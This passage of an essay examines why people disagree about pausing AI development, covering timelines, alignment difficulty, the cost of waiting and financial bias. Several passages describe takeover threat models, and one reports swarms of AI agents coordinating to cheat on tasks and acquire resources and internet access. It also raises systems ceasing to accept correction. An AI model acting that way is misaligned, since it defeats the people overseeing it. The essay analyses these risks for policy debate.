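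The sand argument works best for extreme pessimists, and only if their rivals share the pessimism. If the US and Chinese governments each saw a 90% chance that winning the race meant extinction, they would hardly need inspectors to enforce a halt. At 10%, each might still be tempted to race, and an agreement would need much stronger enforcement. A pessimist who expects governments to keep putting the risk at 10% can reasonably have little hope of a halt and still believe that everyone would be better off with one.

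People's work also doesn't reliably show what speed they want. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a 2025 post by a self-described alignment pessimist, distinguishes efforts to stop the race from efforts to make superintelligence go well if the race continues, and argues that supporting one plan is no reason to oppose the other. Because far more money goes to the second kind of work, even someone who thinks a halt is unlikely might expect an extra dollar to do more good for the first. One commenter added that, by the same reasoning, people who expect the race to end in disaster should still put some effort into making it safer if nobody else is doing so.

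### Optimists who disagree about slowing

Amodei and Decker both think careful companies can make AI much safer, and that a lead makes it easier for them to take precautions. Yet Decker expects a pause in 2026 to look silly in hindsight, while Amodei considers this the most dangerous period in AI development and wants companies to slow down enough to get through it.

Decker and Amodei differ mainly in how soon they expect serious danger. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, while Amodei warned in September that AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. Both claims could be true, since an internet takeover is a smaller disaster than extinction, but they suggest very different degrees of urgency. If Decker came to expect a catastrophe next year, his faith in careful companies would be a reason to give them more time.

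They are not exact opposites on policy either. Amodei rejects a complete pause, and Decker accepts that a company might delay a model that looks dangerous. Belrose, an optimist, opposed pausing more firmly in 2023. Manheim pointed out that his proposed pause would begin only after several countries had time to prepare. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* records Belrose's reply that this changed nothing, because too few countries would join.

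Belrose and Amodei also differ about how much an extra year would help, but much of this difference may come from when they were writing. Amodei, like Belrose, sees little sense in a slowdown in 2023, so the two might have wanted the same speed that year.

Conversely, people who disagree about the danger sometimes want the same rule. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan does not think an intelligence explosion is near. In September 2026, responding to an Anthropic chart on how much of the company's work AI had taken over, he argued that delegating tasks to AI is far from automating a whole process, and further still from faster progress. He noted that AI already writes nearly all the code at many software companies, but their products have come out only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify well and leave them the work between tasks, which is hard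 to describe but essential.

Narayanan welcomes this human bottleneck because it keeps people in control. He therefore thinks it would be better to regulate closed loops, in which AI improves AI without people, than computing power. Amodei expects such a loop to be possible soon and wants a waiting period to prevent it. They could support much the same law, although Amodei would expect it to slow AI down and Narayanan might expect it to change very little for years.

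### Kokotajlo and Erdil

The discussion between Kokotajlo and Erdil that Patel published on 27 November 2026 is the clearest recent example of how much the expected speed of AI progress matters. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on more than he thought they would. They disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%, and Erdil at around 20%.

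Erdil said the disagreement was mainly about whether there will be a software-only singularity. In this scenario, the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but better AI systems find much more efficient ways to use them, which produces still better systems. This loop runs long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence to be confident that this will happen. Kokotajlo thinks progress will most likely accelerate a lot once AI has automated AI research, though he admits some uncertainty.

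Erdil thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. But his median date for full automation is 2040, so he thinks there will probably be time to pause later. Waiting also has a political advantage, because more people may understand the stakes by then.

The difference in odds is enough to reverse the choice between pausing now and waiting, even if both men agree about alignment. Suppose the world will accept only one pause. It would last 12 months if it began now, and 18 months if it began in 2029, when more people would understand the danger. If an intelligence explosion comes first, the later pause never happens. With a 20% chance of an explosion, waiting gives an average of 14.4 months of pause, which is better than 12. With a 50% chance, it gives only 9. These lengths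 are invented, but whatever the lengths, a 50% chance means the later pause would have to be at least twice as long as the early one to be worth waiting for.

Kokotajlo's group also doesn't accept that the world gets only one short pause. Lifland hopes an immediate pause would help win a deal with China. If it did, stopping early would lead to a longer slowdown.

The two men do not have identical beliefs about alignment, however. They also disagreed about how well AI systems would treat people they greatly outnumber and outthink, and about how much it matters that current systems mostly seem nice. Both disagreements are partly about how hard alignment is.

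By a rough calculation, their trust in the AI systems could matter as much as their forecasts. Suppose one person thinks an intelligence explosion would lead to a loss of control 60% of the time and another thinks 20%. (Neither Kokotajlo nor Erdil gave these figures.) If the chance of an explosion before 2029 is 50%, the risk of losing control is 30% for the first person and 10% for the second. If the chance is 20%, the risks are 12% and 4%. The difference in trust therefore changes the risk by a factor of 3, and the difference in forecasts changes it by a factor of 2.5. It takes both to go from 30% to 4%.

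There is little evidence on whether AI models will stay nice. A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* listed one argument for optimism, without fully endorsing it, which is that a superintelligence would need to be only very slightly nice to leave people the solar system, and exactly zero niceness would be strange. On the other side, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an article marking a year since the book of that name, describes swarms of AI agents that spent the summer of 2026 coordinating to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access. Those agents came from the same generation of models that most users find pleasant. Niceness in conversation is therefore weak evidence about how large groups of agents will behave, though it doesn't follow that more capable models will be worse.

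Patel introduced Kokotajlo as thinking AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he expects people to lose control of AI within a couple of years unless they slow the companies down substantially, but doesn't think it likely that everyone will be dead by then.

Both men thought that the gap between 20% and 50% was not huge, and that either figure was high enough that society needs a serious plan, which it lacks. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may later need a global treaty. Amodei wants to coordinate with China too, but his plan keeps the export controls. On China, the two men may therefore be closer to each other than either is to Amodei, even though one thinks it is too early to pause and the other wants to pause immediately.

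### The price of waiting

Some people accept that AI is dangerous and still oppose a delay because they think waiting would mean giving up too much. For example, wolajacy would rather face a moderate existential risk than never have superintelligence. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, addresses the same worry in *Stop!* (2026) but favours a delay. He agrees that advanced AI can save lives, but thinks specialised systems, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold and self-driving cars, could provide such benefits without superintelligence. He also thinks companies have only just begun to put existing models to use.

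Neither Ralston nor wolajacy claims to know that superintelligence would be a disaster. They disagree most about how many of AI's benefits require it. If Ralston is right, people could still cure diseases and grow richer during a halt on superintelligence, so they would lose little by waiting. wolajacy thinks most of the benefits worth having require taking the dangerous step of building it.

The simple model of slowdown length shows how large this effect can be. The next table varies only how much is lost by waiting. It keeps the initial risk of catastrophe at 50% and assumes that research lowers it by about 10% a year (k = 0.1).

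| Value lost in each year of delay | Best length of slowdown | Risk left when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 years | 9% |
| 2% | 11 years | 17% |
| 5% | 4 years | 33% |
| 10% | None | 50% |

One person could therefore want a 17-year slowdown while another with the same beliefs about alignment wants none. The slowdown would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 9%, but the second person would accept the 50% risk.

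Few people would put the yearly loss at 10% if they considered only the delay in benefits to society as a whole. They might if they feared that an authoritarian rival would take a permanent lead, or if they cared mainly about living to see the benefits themselves. An American's chance of dying in a given year is about 1% at around age 60 and about 10% in the late 80s. People of those ages who counted only their own lives, and valued only what came after superintelligence, would be in the first and last rows of the table, respectively.

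Grace had heard a version of this motive in conversation by 2022. People who believe that AI could bring very long and happy lives know that a few years' delay hardly matters to later generations, but their own generation could die just before the benefits arrive. Grace lists this among motives that people may not fully endorse. Missing those benefits is still a real downside of delay, and hiding the motive is worse than having it. If someone wants AI within their lifetime but argues only about alignment, opponents will respond to the alignment argument without addressing that person's actual reason.

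### Choosing the speed first

This raises the suspicion that many people choose a speed first and then find an estimate of alignment difficulty to justify it. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* makes this charge against people who want the status of building superintelligence and then convince themselves that they would do it most safely. A commenter listed other biases that could push people the same way, including wanting wealth, wanting to feel important or in control, not wanting to look odd in front of friends, and assuming that things are basically fine.

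According to *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, Matthew Barnett and Erdil, who oppose the pessimists, find it suspicious that people worried about AI use so many different arguments to reach the same conclusion. This could be a sign that the conclusion came first, or that AI could go wrong in several ways. We can't tell which from the number of arguments.

Pessimists sometimes admit to wishful thinking too. The halt supporter in *Simulating the rest of the political disagreement* said they had misjudged a ten-year coalition partly because they wanted to live in a world where it had more power.

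Money is the most obvious source of bias. Carlsmith accepted a stake in Anthropic when he joined, at least for now, and acknowledged in the comments that employees with equity lose money when the company puts safety before commercial success. They could lose a great deal if the company left the race. Another Anthropic employee said that equity played a tiny part in their judgement compared with pressures such as their social circle and a stable, prestigious job. A reader pointed out that people are not aware of everything that influences them, and the employee agreed that outsiders had good reason to be sceptical. Karnofsky disclosed in *We're Not Ready* that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

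These interests could bias people's estimates, but they don't show that any estimate is wrong. Some people with such interests also say things that could cost their companies money. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board when he called on AI companies to pause algorithmic progress, though Patel notes that he was speaking as a private citizen. Carlsmith had published many of his views about AI risk before he went to Anthropic, so readers can check whether those views change. He expected to be much more worried about misalignment than the typical employee there.

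In other cases, people changed their estimate first and their preferred speed afterwards. One participant in an online discussion had wanted to build AI before someone evil did, but dropped the idea after realising how hard alignment was. Amodei cites the events of 2026 as his reason for wanting to slow down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes how a METR report in November led several forecasters, including Christiano, to reconsider how soon powerful AI would arrive. He reports Christiano's call for a pause alongside Christiano's new forecast.

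Other people have changed their forecasts and kept their position. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades. They had just founded Mechanize, which, as *You Better Mechanize* describes, aimed to speed up the automation of work. Erdil's median for full automation is now only 14 years away, yet he still thinks it is too early to pause. Kokotajlo's group also moved its dates earlier in 2026, and it wanted a slowdown both before and after. Their positions may never have depended on the forecasts, but neither new forecast needed to change them anyway. Fourteen years is still a long time to wait if a pause can last only one or two, and someone who already wants to stop can hardly want it more because the danger is closer.

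A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* had tried a more direct check by taking people through the whole argument that alignment is hard, making sure they understood each step. Some still rejected particular steps, and seemed sincere. They doubted, for example, that an intelligence explosion was likely, or that a system willing to accept correction would stop accepting it as it became more capable. The commenter thought people were often both biased and honest in their disagreement. Another participant objected that people willing to sit through such a conversation are probably not the ones whose decisions keep the race going.

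This evidence is all anecdotal, and no study seems to have recorded people's estimates before and after they took a job at an AI company or a public position on pausing, so nobody can say how common motivated estimates are. But the pessimists who work at Anthropic don't fit the simplest version of the suspicion, that people adopt whatever estimate justifies their work. Someone looking for an excuse to build AI would do better to believe that alignment is easy, and Carlsmith and Karnofsky say it is hard. If they are fooling themselves, it is more likely to be about how much good a careful company does, how little would change if it stopped, or some other belief that is just as convenient and even harder to check.
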